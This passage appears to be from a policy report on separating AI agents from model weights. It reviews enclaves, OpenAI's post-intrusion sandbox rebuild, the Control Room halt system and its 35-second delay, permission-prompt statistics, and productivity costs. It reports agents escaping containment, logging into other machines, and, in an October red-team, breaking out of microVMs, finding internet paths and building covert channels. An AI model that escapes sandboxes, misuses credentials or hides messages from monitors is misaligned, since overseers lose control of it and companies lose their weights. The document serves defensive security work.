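An enclave has to fit in one facility, which conflicts with training a single model at several sites. Machines that train together usually exchange updates at every step, often thousands of times a day. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of updates takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. These updates need as much protection as the weights, since someone with an old checkpoint and every later update can add the updates to the checkpoint to get the new model.

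Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule may make such training infeasible. They mention only one alternative, which they call speculative. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, updates could be carried between sites on physical media once a day. They would reconsider the rule if someone showed that long-distance links could withstand a state attacker, but they doubt that even several encryption devices in a row are enough. The rule has little effect on companies that can fit a training run in one facility, but it could affect where other companies build.

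The other practical objection is time. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Secure facilities take years to build, and chip designers have to include security features before manufacturing begins. Existing chips fall short because, for example, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on the host machine's processor, and commercial chips generally aren't guaranteed to withstand physical attack.

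The defenses could arrive after the models they are meant to protect. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. They also quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously.

However, companies can separate agents from weights without waiting for all of this. Most of the long delays come from trying to stop foreign intelligence services, and Ruth's agent won't intercept radio emissions or tamper with a chip at the factory. With existing data centers and software, a company can keep separate accounts, block network paths, sign code and restrict interfaces. RAND asks for much of this at SL3. These measures would not stop a determined state, but they would close the direct routes from a staff agent's session to the checkpoint store.

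### Secrets that stay outside

An enclave protects weights because they are large and can stay in one place. A company's training methods have neither property. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five-level approach to these methods. An important idea may exist in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of dozens of employees. Some of the most valuable ideas fit in a few sentences, so limits on outgoing data barely slow their theft.

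Such ideas are worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model that can be used at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it.

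Agents make this worse because they need to read the code they work on. If Ruth's agent can search the whole codebase, it can find the company's training methods without accessing a checkpoint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization as the main defense, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires. It begins as an informal habit at their level 2 and becomes a formal system at level 3. At level 4, the operating system enforces the divisions, and the company may not use AI coding assistants that run elsewhere. An agent that serves several teams and can access everything each of them needs would undo these divisions.

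The SL5 Standard gives these secrets some protection because it also cuts the research environment off from outside networks. An agent there could read a training method but would have trouble sending it out. If a company builds an enclave but leaves its research environment connected to the internet, its methods get much less protection. That may still be a reasonable choice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

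### Hardware that never releases the weights

An enclave still contains machines where properly signed code can read the weights. RAND proposed a stricter alternative at SL5, modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a cryptographic key without revealing it. Banks and the authorities that issue the web's security certificates already keep keys this way. A version for AI would store the weights, answer queries and perform limited fine-tuning, but would have no operation for reading out the weights. This restriction would be built into the hardware, so even properly signed code could not remove it.

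This would protect against agents better than checking permissions does, because no stolen credential, mistaken approval or edited access list can authorize an operation that the device doesn't support. An agent that took over the surrounding cluster, as OpenAI's agent did in July to the cluster running the package service, could misuse the model but not copy the weights. It could still collect the model's answers to train an imitation. Flaws in the device's design would also be hard to fix after manufacture.

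Nobody had built such a device when RAND described it, and major problems remain unsolved. Large models run on many chips at once, so the devices would have to exchange data quickly without exposing it. Companies also need to copy a model to more devices when demand rises, so there must be a way to transfer weights between devices. The more freedom researchers have in fine-tuning, the more the results may reveal about the weights.

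Confidential computing is a partial step that encrypts data in memory and prevents the rest of the machine and its administrators from seeing what the protected program is doing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research to rank possible work on AI security. The experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, though the experts produced the ranking.

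A company using the device would still need an enclave. RAND expected initial training and some interpretability research to need an isolated network, because they require more freedom than the device allows. The company would load the finished weights into the device on that network, and no other storage device holding the weights could leave the network.

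## OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

When OpenAI rebuilt its research environment after the July intrusion, it mainly isolated the code that its models run, whereas an enclave isolates the weights. The company described the work in posts from August to November 2026, with far more detail on sandboxes and network connections than on who may open the storage that holds weights.

### What OpenAI changed

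OpenAI began with the services that many workloads shared. According to its technical report, the company first blocked the sandboxes from reaching the package service, then removed the service from the sandbox system. It also deleted the private network links between the sandboxes and a service that fetched web pages for them. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added that the company had removed other potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges. It gave no figures and did not specify whether those privileges belonged to people, service accounts or agents.

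OpenAI also changed its sandboxes, and now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in microVMs, which are small virtual machines that each have their own kernel (the core of the operating system). An ordinary container hides other programs and files from the code inside it, but it shares the host machine's kernel. A successful attack on that kernel could expose the whole machine, as The Stack explains. With a microVM, an agent that breaks out of its container is still inside a virtual machine.

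Two separate layers of network controls surround this code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. If an agent disables the sandbox's rules, the cluster's rules still apply. OpenAI also added controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. It designed these controls so that a single compromise would not open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

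On September 20, an internal model doing an ordinary search task got online through a misconfigured DNS server, the kind of server that turns web names into addresses. That one misconfiguration seems to have been enough to give it access. Many workloads had not yet moved to the new setup in August, so this run may not have had every new control.

OpenAI then cut live internet access from all training of its most advanced models, Constantin (2026) reported on October 24 in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. The models now practice searching and browsing on a stored copy of the web. In August, OpenAI was still willing to let some research workloads fetch live pages, case by case. Full isolation is not yet possible because OpenAI needs some outside connections to run and monitor the experiments.

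| Change | Status | Month of latest description |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the shared package service from the sandbox system | Done | August |
| Isolating, restricting or replacing other supporting services | Under way | August |
| Reducing standing access | Done, to an unknown extent | August |
| Running high-risk and untrusted code in microVMs | Required, but many workloads had yet to move | August |
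| Two layers of network isolation for that code | Done | August |
| Narrowing outbound access across all research clusters | Under way | August |
| Tightening access to weights | Under way, without detail | August |
| Training frontier models without live internet | Done | October |
| Central halt system for frontier research workloads | Done | November |
| Central halt system for other research workloads | Under way | November |
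| Halting immediately instead of within 35 seconds | Planned | November |

The August entries are the hardest to classify because OpenAI lists its measures under "Changes made" in the technical report but describes many of them as still in progress. The table lists those as under way.

### Where the boundary runs

Code in one of the new sandboxes can reach only offline resources, not the live internet, other sandboxes or OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026). Weight storage is presumably part of that infrastructure, so sandboxed code should be unable to connect to it.

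The model can run outside the sandbox, which OpenAI describes as an isolated virtual computer that executes the actions a model requests. The SL5 Standard similarly separates running the model from executing its actions, but it requires the machines running the model to be in their own enclave.

OpenAI does not appear to have such an enclave. In August it wrote of pausing frontier models running "in research clusters", so at least some machines that load weights are in the research environment. The affected model family's checkpoints were also there until the July lockdown, and OpenAI's August posts do not mention moving other models' checkpoints.

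What staff can reach is harder to establish, because the most detailed public account is two years old.

| Who or what | Access to weights | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code that a model runs in a sandbox | None, if the boundary holds | Accounts from October 2026 |
| Machines running the model | Weights loaded in memory | Inference from August 2026 |
| Staff | Storage, after multi-party authorization and for a limited time | OpenAI's account from June 2024 |
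| Agents working with a staff member's access | Unclear | No rule in the August 2026 posts |

### The 2024 design

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described storage for weights inside the research environment. Employees requested access through an internal service called AccessManager, which sent each request to the approvers named in a policy. Access to weights needed more than one approval and expired unless somebody renewed it. OpenAI published this almost a year before Anthropic announced its two-party control.

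AccessManager also used GPT-4 to suggest which role an employee should request, in order to steer people toward specific roles rather than broad ones. People checked the suggestion before anyone received access. This is a sensible use of a model, but it makes the human check more important, because an employee who only wanted to read a log might request a suggested role without noticing that it included weights.

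Several of the 2024 protections should have made July's events difficult. The research environment blocked all outbound traffic except to approved destinations. Only authorized workloads and users could fetch secrets, and OpenAI restricted who could start the pipelines that build its infrastructure. But these rules did not stop agents that had taken over an authorized service or token. The agents got online through the package service, which had permission to make outside connections, and they reached the secrets store with tokens that the store accepted.

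In its 2026 design, OpenAI assumes that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine, and adds further controls behind each one. The change from 2024 is clearest in how OpenAI treats private network links. In 2024 it used them extensively to avoid routes over the public internet, but in 2026 it lists them among the paths through which a workload might indirectly get out.

OpenAI had also proposed more ambitious protections in 2024. The Decoder reported at the time that these included keeping weights encrypted until they reach an accelerator and letting only authorized accelerators decrypt them. An agent that copied a checkpoint from storage would then get a file it couldn't use. OpenAI also proposed that AI systems work offline, which it has now adopted for frontier training. Its August posts do not say whether it built the encryption. The technical report mentions rekeying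 the affected checkpoints, which suggests that OpenAI encrypts at least some stored weights but doesn't show where it decrypts them.

It is also uncertain whether the 2024 approval rule still applies. OpenAI wrote on August 26 that it was "further controlling access to model weights", which implies that earlier controls remain, but it did not explain what the further controls were.

### Stopping a run

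TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's responders were slow to stop the runs in July and that a halt mechanism failed during the September escape. OpenAI has since built a central system that tracks its research workloads and can cut them off from the models they use, as described in OpenAI's *Control Room*.

A monitoring model reads an agent's reasoning and actions and, if it finds a serious problem, sends the workload's identifier to Control Room. The next time that workload requests output, the software running the model checks whether the workload still has permission and refuses the request. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to stored permission checks, which take a little while to refresh.

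If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. An agent that crashed Control Room would therefore block its own requests. Tampering is harder to handle because the system has to detect it first.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitor orders the run to stop. Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, responders were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Most of the possible loss therefore comes before the order to stop. At 1 gigabit per second, an agent could copy 450 gigabytes in an hour, nearly half of the illustrative one-terabyte model, compared with about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds.

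Automatic stops reduce that risk. By November, monitors could pause a workload without waiting for a person when the danger was serious enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. To protect weights, a job should also stop automatically when a sandbox, or an account an agent uses, requests a checkpoint.

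Control Room works by blocking further model output, but a copying program that an agent has already started can keep running without it. As with an expired token, someone would have to stop that program separately. The system also may not cover Ruth's agent. OpenAI names training, evaluation and data processing as the workloads, and a coding assistant on an employee's laptop doesn't clearly fit among them.

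### The October test

OpenAI tested the new boundary by having its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes the exercise. The attackers included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and another internal frontier model. Their goals were to get online, cross internal security boundaries, and contact agents working on separate tasks. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI gave the attackers the infrastructure's source code, configuration and documentation.

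The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 200 billion tokens is about 150 billion words, far more than a human security team could write or read. The agents found three broad kinds of weakness.

**Escapes from the virtual machines.** Some agents combined several software flaws to escape a microVM and run code on the machine underneath. They found more than one combination that worked, so the extra layer makes escape harder but doesn't rule it out.

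Even after OpenAI removed the package service, the sandboxes still needed to connect to a few services for logging, measurement and authentication. QbitAI reports that in nearly every one of these services, the agents found a flaw or a bad setting that gave them limited internet access. The package service had posed the same general problem.

**Hidden channels between tasks.** Agents in separate sandboxes passed each other test messages through shared hardware and storage. Most of these channels were slow and hard to use. In most of the tests, the researchers told the agents which way to send the message or how to encode it. In one test, they supplied only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents worked out the rest.

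OpenAI sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to open-source projects that build sandboxes, including Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker's Moby. It also began monitoring for the hidden channels. According to Constantin, OpenAI concluded that the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

The test was harder on the sandbox than a normal training run in one respect, because an agent in a normal run would not have the infrastructure's source code. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often agents would escape during ordinary work, but much better evidence that capable models can escape when they try. A company needs to know this when deciding how much to rely on a sandbox.

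The test is less informative about weights because none of its three goals was to read a checkpoint, though an agent that crossed an internal boundary might have been able to read one. According to Constantin, the agents also attacked from inside the sandboxes, so the test does not show what an agent could do from an employee's session, where it would start with that employee's permissions.

### Why a sandbox is not a permission

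A sandbox limits what an agent's code can connect to, while credential separation limits which requests the weight store will accept and works even if the agent can connect to the store. They are easy to confuse because both keep the agent from getting the weights, but they fail in different ways.

| | The agent's credentials cannot open the weight store | The agent's credentials can open it |
|---|---|---|
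| **The sandbox holds** | The agent has neither a connection nor permission | The agent has permission but no connection |
| **The sandbox fails** | The agent can connect, but the store refuses it | The agent can read the weights |

If an agent escapes its sandbox and reaches the store, but its credentials do not cover checkpoints, the store rejects its request. The agent then needs another way to get access, such as a stronger credential or a flaw in the store itself. It may find a stronger credential on the machine that runs the sandbox, since such machines often have credentials of their own. In July, agents that broke out onto a machine in OpenAI's cluster used it to move through connected systems.

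The two protections are therefore independent only if the escaped agent finds nothing useful on the host. A company can arrange this by keeping credentials for the weight store off any machine that runs sandboxes. Machines that load checkpoints need those credentials, so they should not run sandboxes. OpenAI does not indicate in its August posts whether it keeps the two kinds of machine separate.

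In the opposite case, the sandbox works but somebody has given the agent a credential for the store. The agent still can't copy a checkpoint if the store is outside the sandbox. But if an administrator adds the store to the sandbox's permitted connections, perhaps so that an evaluation can run, the sandbox no longer protects it.

An agent could also leak the credential without the weights. A hidden channel carrying 100 bits per second, a rate chosen only for illustration, would take about 2,500 years to send a one-terabyte checkpoint but under three seconds to send a 256-bit key. Another agent with a better connection could then use the key. The slow channels in the October test therefore pose little direct threat to weights, but they are a good reason to keep powerful credentials out of sandboxes.

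Credential separation can also fail first, as it did at the package service in June. If a weight store had a similar flaw, limiting the agent's permissions would do little to protect the weights, but a working sandbox could still keep the agent from reaching the store.

OpenAI's technical report describes a case where one security layer held after another had failed. On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the network controls stopped it. It then got out through the package service. The network controls were separate from the sandbox but depended on that service being secure.

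### What this means for staff agents

Isolation suits a training run because the company can prepare almost everything the model needs in advance. It suits Ruth's agent less well because the agent has to read the shared codebase, look up last night's error log and submit jobs to the cluster, and OpenAI's sandbox would block all three. Once an agent needs those connections, its safety depends mostly on what its credentials permit.

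OpenAI's November 18 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, assigns sandboxes to the research stage. For internal deployment, which includes agents like Ruth's, it emphasizes testing a model's alignment and closely monitoring its behavior. Testing and monitoring are useful, but neither prevents the checkpoint store from accepting a request.

One of OpenAI's August rules could help indirectly by requiring stronger sandboxes for workloads that execute model-generated code. If the rule covers the evaluation script that Ruth's agent edited, the nightly job would have to run the script in a sandbox with no route to the checkpoint store. The script could then query the model but not copy it, so the agent could not use a more privileged job to obtain the weights.

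OpenAI probably doesn't mean the rule so broadly. Where agents write much of a company's research code, that code will include the programs that load and train models, which need access to weights. OpenAI must draw a line, perhaps between code that a model writes and runs during an experiment and code that people have reviewed. The August post does not define "model-generated", and where the line falls matters a great deal for Ruth's script.

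The largest gap is that neither the August posts nor the technical report states whether an agent using an employee's access can open weight storage. This is a practical concern because OpenAI described in July how a model logged in to its owner's other machines. Reducing standing privileges may have fixed the problem, or it may have left Ruth with an approved hour of access that her agent can share.

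OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. That documentation would be a natural place for OpenAI to answer this question. It is modeled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still writing the framework. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

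A safety case for weights would need a specific claim, such as "no credential available to an agent can read a checkpoint". The evidence would include a list of every account that can open the checkpoint store, the machines that hold each account's credentials, and the people or programs that can change the list. It would also include a test in which an agent starts in an employee's logged-in session, as Ruth's does, with a real task that a checkpoint would make easier.

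## What separation costs in agent productivity

Closing the weight store to agents will slow some work. Engineers have to build and maintain the separation. Agents have to wait when a task needs the weights and a person must approve it, and they can no longer finish some tasks at all. Staff also spend time moving work across the boundary, as Ruth would if she had to package a diagnostic program for review instead of opening a session next to the checkpoint.

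The public evidence on lost productivity is uneven. OpenAI has described delays without quantifying them, Anthropic has published detailed figures on approvals, and one careful study measures lost tasks. Nobody seems to have measured the staff time.

### What OpenAI's pauses were for

OpenAI wrote on August 18, 2026 that meeting its new security standards for research environments took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not quantify the cost or the delays. Its pauses are the best available evidence of how long the delays were, but several of them had more than one purpose.

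| What OpenAI paused | When in 2026 | What the time was for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of the long-running model | After May, ending some weeks before July 20 | Alignment and monitoring |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or go online | From July, lifted one workload at a time | Isolation |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, before August 18 | Isolation and monitoring |
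| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | Evidence of alignment, and checks on the safeguards |
| Many training and evaluation workloads for Astra | Still paused on August 18 | Moving to more isolated systems |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Fixing a network gap and testing the fix |

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The September pause followed the DNS failure. OpenAI first stopped only the affected run, then extended the pause to its other top models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The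 end date comes from OpenAI's November overview. The company announced on October 23 that it had resumed training and internal use, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Isolation accounts for a good part of this delay. It was the only reason for the July restrictions and for moving the Astra workloads, and one reason for the two-week pause. But most of the isolation work separated model-written code from the internet and other systems. Only two items on OpenAI's lists, fewer standing privileges and tighter access to weights, concern permissions, and OpenAI doesn't say how much delay either caused. So nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay came from keeping agents' credentials away from weights, and it could be a small fraction.

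Monitoring is the only item with a figure. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, though the share varies a lot between workloads. That is a large continuing expense, and a company might still choose to monitor even if it separated access perfectly.

A company that built separation in advance would probably lose less productivity than OpenAI did during the pauses. OpenAI had to stop running work, inspect each workload and move it, and it also had to investigate an intrusion. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the investigation alone had likely used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. That expense should be counted as a cost of having too little separation.

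An isolated environment needs upkeep after it is built. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The first version of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that plans and talks to the user outside, and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams then complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. An environment for model weights would likely need similar repairs in its first year.

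### Boundaries can reduce the number of approvals

Evidence suggests that tighter security reduces interruptions for coding agents when it takes the form of a fixed boundary, although people usually expect it to increase them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before almost every command or file change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox like the one around Codex, but with a list of approved sites that the agent may reach. The agent needs permission less often inside those limits, and it asks the user before reaching a new site. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%. It doesn't say how much working time this saved, and a prompt that takes two seconds to dismiss wastes little time unless the agent sits idle until somebody notices it.

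Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts they saw, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Many users had also stopped answering prompts individually. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing any Python or similar program to run, which permits nearly anything, and another 5% allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

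A high approval rate could mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of when they appeared in the session.

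The testers were not working on their own code, and people may be more careful when their own work is at risk. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer that performed best in the comparison. These facts do less to explain the decline within a session, which also fits older findings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to repeated warnings and did not always understand the requests they were shown.

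Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted the automated reviewer, its users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The comparison was not randomized, so the engineers who switched may already have been the ones who used agents most, and the number of code changes is a poor measure of their value. The 25% is better read as a rough upper estimate of the productivity gain from avoiding constant prompting.

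Automated review also reduces agent productivity, though only slightly. Anthropic reports that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, or about 40. A faster version that skipped the reasoning step would have wrongly blocked 850. After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once.

These prompts differ from the approvals that guard weights, which require a response from a second person and should be rare. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The figures are relevant to weights mainly because an approver who gets dozens of requests a day may end up behaving like the testers.

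### Tasks that agents fail under tighter rules

The most useful test of how restrictions affect an agent's work is *Permission Denied* (2026), by Davidovich, Amar and colleagues at the agent company Accomplish AI. It gave 12 coding agents the same 89 command-line tasks under three sets of rules, with three attempts at each. In the open setting, the agents had full administrator rights. The middle setting removed only those rights. The strict setting also limited the agents to 205 internet domains and let them write only in a small workspace.

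Under the strict rules, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but by far the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop and cost only 21% more. A company that measured only success rates would therefore miss much of the added expense.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because the rules prohibited something the task itself required. On the other 82, the runs ended as follows:

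| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights caused about three-quarters of the drop. The agents rarely gave up and usually looked for workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of tools from source code. In a close reading of 200 runs by one model, Davidovich and colleagues traced nearly all the added cost to these workarounds. On one of the two tasks in that sample, the model succeeded about as often as before, but its typical cost nearly tripled.

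The losses were concentrated in the 32 tasks where the benchmark's standard solution broke under the strict rules but a different one existed. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks where the standard solution still worked, success went from 73.8% to 71.8%, which is within the noise. A company can find out which group a task belongs to before any agent attempts it by replaying a known solution under the new rules.

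These results don't directly predict how restricting access to weights would affect productivity. The strict rules blocked writing and network connections but left files readable, whereas a rule that protects weights mainly blocks reading. Ruth's agent would lose access only to the checkpoint and keep its packages and workspace. The agents in the test also weren't told the rules and discovered each one through an error message. A company can tell its agents what is off limits and what to use instead, which should save some of the wasted effort.

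Training agents to work with minimal permissions may preserve more productivity. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model trained this way scored 34 points higher on completing tasks safely than the untrained model, though both had the same written rules. Its ordinary success rate also rose. The gains carried over poorly to a different benchmark, where the trained model did no better than the untrained one under the default instructions, so agents would probably need practice with a company's own weight-access interface.

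### An estimate of the waiting

No company has published how long its agents wait for weights, so the following figures are assumptions. A group runs 200 agent tasks a day. Some of these tasks need one operation each on weights, and approval takes 20 minutes per operation.

waiting = tasks × share needing weights × operations per task × wait per operation

If 2% of tasks need weights, four tasks wait for a total of 80 minutes. If 30% do, 60 tasks wait for a total of 20 hours.

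Suppose an average task takes an agent one hour, so that 200 tasks make 25 eight-hour workdays. OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). At that ratio, 25 agent-workdays would belong to a group of about eight people, and the waiting would come to between 10 minutes and two and a half hours per person per day.

People don't have to wait for the agent during that time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who keeps three or four agent sessions open and checks on them when necessary. If one session stalls for 20 minutes, he can work on the others. The delay matters more when the next decision depends on the stalled session's result.

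The same rule would affect teams very differently. These placements are guesses based on which tasks need direct access to weights under an enclave design:

| Team | What its agents mostly do | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Product and internal tools | Edit code, fix tests, read logs | At or below 2% |
| Evaluation | Send test questions to models and score the answers | Near 2% with a query interface, near 30% if scripts load checkpoints |
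| Serving | Convert checkpoints and load them on new hardware | Near 30% |
| Training | Resume runs, compare and fine-tune checkpoints | Near 30% or above |
| Interpretability | Measure what happens inside a model | Near 30% or above, unless an interface offers the measurement |

Ruth's team could move from one end to the other without changing its research, simply by getting a service that answers test questions.

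### Batching and pre-approved jobs

Suppose the 60 tasks at the high end belong to six experiments, each with ten tasks that run in sequence. One request at the start of each experiment can cover all ten tasks, so only the first has to wait, and the total wait falls from 20 hours to two. At the low end, one request for all four tasks would cut the wait from 80 minutes to 20.

Batching unrelated requests interrupts the approver less often but makes agents wait longer. If 60 requests arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, one comes in every eight minutes. Holding them until there are ten adds an average of 36 minutes to each request before the 20-minute wait begins. The total wait across all 60 requests rises to 56 hours.

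Batching related work may also improve the review. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Tomas would probably learn more from one description of an experiment than from ten requests to open a file.

Pre-approved job types remove the wait for work that fits them. For example, a company might give a signed evaluation program standing approval to run on any checkpoint from a named list, provided it returns only scores. If such job types covered 80% of the operations, waiting would fall to about 16 minutes a day at the low end and four hours at the high end.

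Job types could grow until they no longer restrict anything. The users who allowed any Python program had, in effect, written a job type with no limits. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also cites a review of permission systems, which found that permissions set in advance may not fit later situations. A job type for weights should therefore specify the program, the checkpoints and the form of the output, and it should expire.

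The 20-minute figure doesn't account for overnight waits or the approver's own time. Anthropic's customer Nuro runs research agents overnight, and an agent that needs approval at one in the morning may wait until nine. That wait alone would last eight hours, six times the low-end group's total waiting for a day. At three minutes per request, approving four requests a day takes 12 minutes and approving 60 takes three hours. If the number of agents per person tripled, the high-end group's approvals would take nine hours a day, which is too much for one person.

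### The disagreement about research

The argument that separation barely reduces productivity is that a staff agent's ordinary work is editing code, running tests and reading logs, and blocking access that a task never uses shouldn't affect the task. RAND's observation that most uses of weights do not need flexible read access supports this, as do the 50 tasks in *Permission Denied* that strict rules barely affected. A fixed boundary can even speed work up by replacing permission prompts, and it can prevent serious accidents. Anthropic reports that in one long internal session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 machines in a cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated reviewer caught it, which would have been unnecessary if the agent had lacked permission to touch those jobs.

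Researchers who study, train or serve models can reply that a count of tasks leaves out what makes their work slow. The estimate assumes one operation per task, but finding out why a checkpoint gives strange answers may take 30, which can't be batched because each depends on the result of the one before. At 20 minutes each, that is 10 hours for one fault that an agent with direct access might find in a morning. These tasks may also be the ones the company values most. Anthropic gives some support to the general point, saying that agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, that its developers are more productive as a result, and that not deploying agents means giving up more as they become more capable. It does not quantify this or mention weights.

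Both sides could be right about their own teams. If so, it would make sense to close the store first to product, tools and most evaluation agents, where the loss looks small, and to build better interfaces before applying the same rule to the rest. The remedy for the 30-look fault is an approved session inside the weight environment, with its own agent and a limit on what can leave. The researcher would then wait only once. The strictest designs prohibit such interactive sessions, so a company that wants protection against foreign intelligence services would have to accept more of the delay.

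### What a company would have to measure

The most important unknown is the share of agent tasks that need weights. A company could quickly get a first estimate by labeling each agent session with a task number and matching those numbers against the weight store's log. One day of 200 tasks would distinguish a share of 2% from one of 30%, but several weeks would be better because the share may change between phases of research.

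The log records what agents opened, which may be more than they needed. Someone would have to review a sample of perhaps 100 tasks that touched weights and decide whether a query, a summary or a dummy checkpoint would have been enough. The number of operations per task matters as much, because the two sides differ on it. Waiting times should include nights and weekends, and the company should report the longest waits as well as the typical one.

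To measure lost tasks, the company could replay completed work under the proposed rules, as Davidovich and colleagues did with their benchmark, and compare success, time and token cost. Staff time is harder to reconstruct afterwards, so the company could introduce the rules to similar teams in random order and have them record the hours they spend preparing code for review, moving results and approving requests. It should publish the interpretability, training and serving figures separately, because a company-wide average would mostly reflect people who never open a checkpoint.

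## What AI companies say they have adopted

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more about how they guard model weights than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI have. None of the six appears to have published a rule on whether an AI agent may use an employee's permission to access weights.

### Six companies and four measures

The table compares the companies' public statements on scoped tokens, separate environments, narrow interfaces and multi-party authorization. "Partly" means a statement covers part of the measure. The dates show when the statements were made, which may be long after the company introduced a control.

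| Company | Scoped tokens | Separate weight environment | Narrow weight-access interface | Multi-party authorization | Agents as holders of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly: less standing access (August 2026) | Partly: secure environments with limited outflow (May 2025) | Not stated as adopted; considered (February 2026) | In place (May 2025) | Mentions "automated accounts" (August 2026) |
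| OpenAI | Partly: less standing access (August 2026) | Partly: isolation of model-written code (August 2026) | In place, without detail (May 2026) | In place (June 2024, May 2026) | No rule; describes one agent's logins (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Partly: agents gain permissions in steps (June 2026) | Planned for a later capability level (April 2026) | Planned for models above a risk threshold (April 2026) | Planned for a later capability level (April 2026) | Yes, as possible insiders; weights not mentioned (June 2026) |
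| Meta | Not stated (February 2025) | Not stated (February 2025) | Not stated (February 2025) | Not stated (February 2025) | Not stated (February 2025) |
| Microsoft | Not stated (February 2025) | Not stated (February 2025) | Not stated (February 2025) | Not stated (February 2025) | Not stated (February 2025) |
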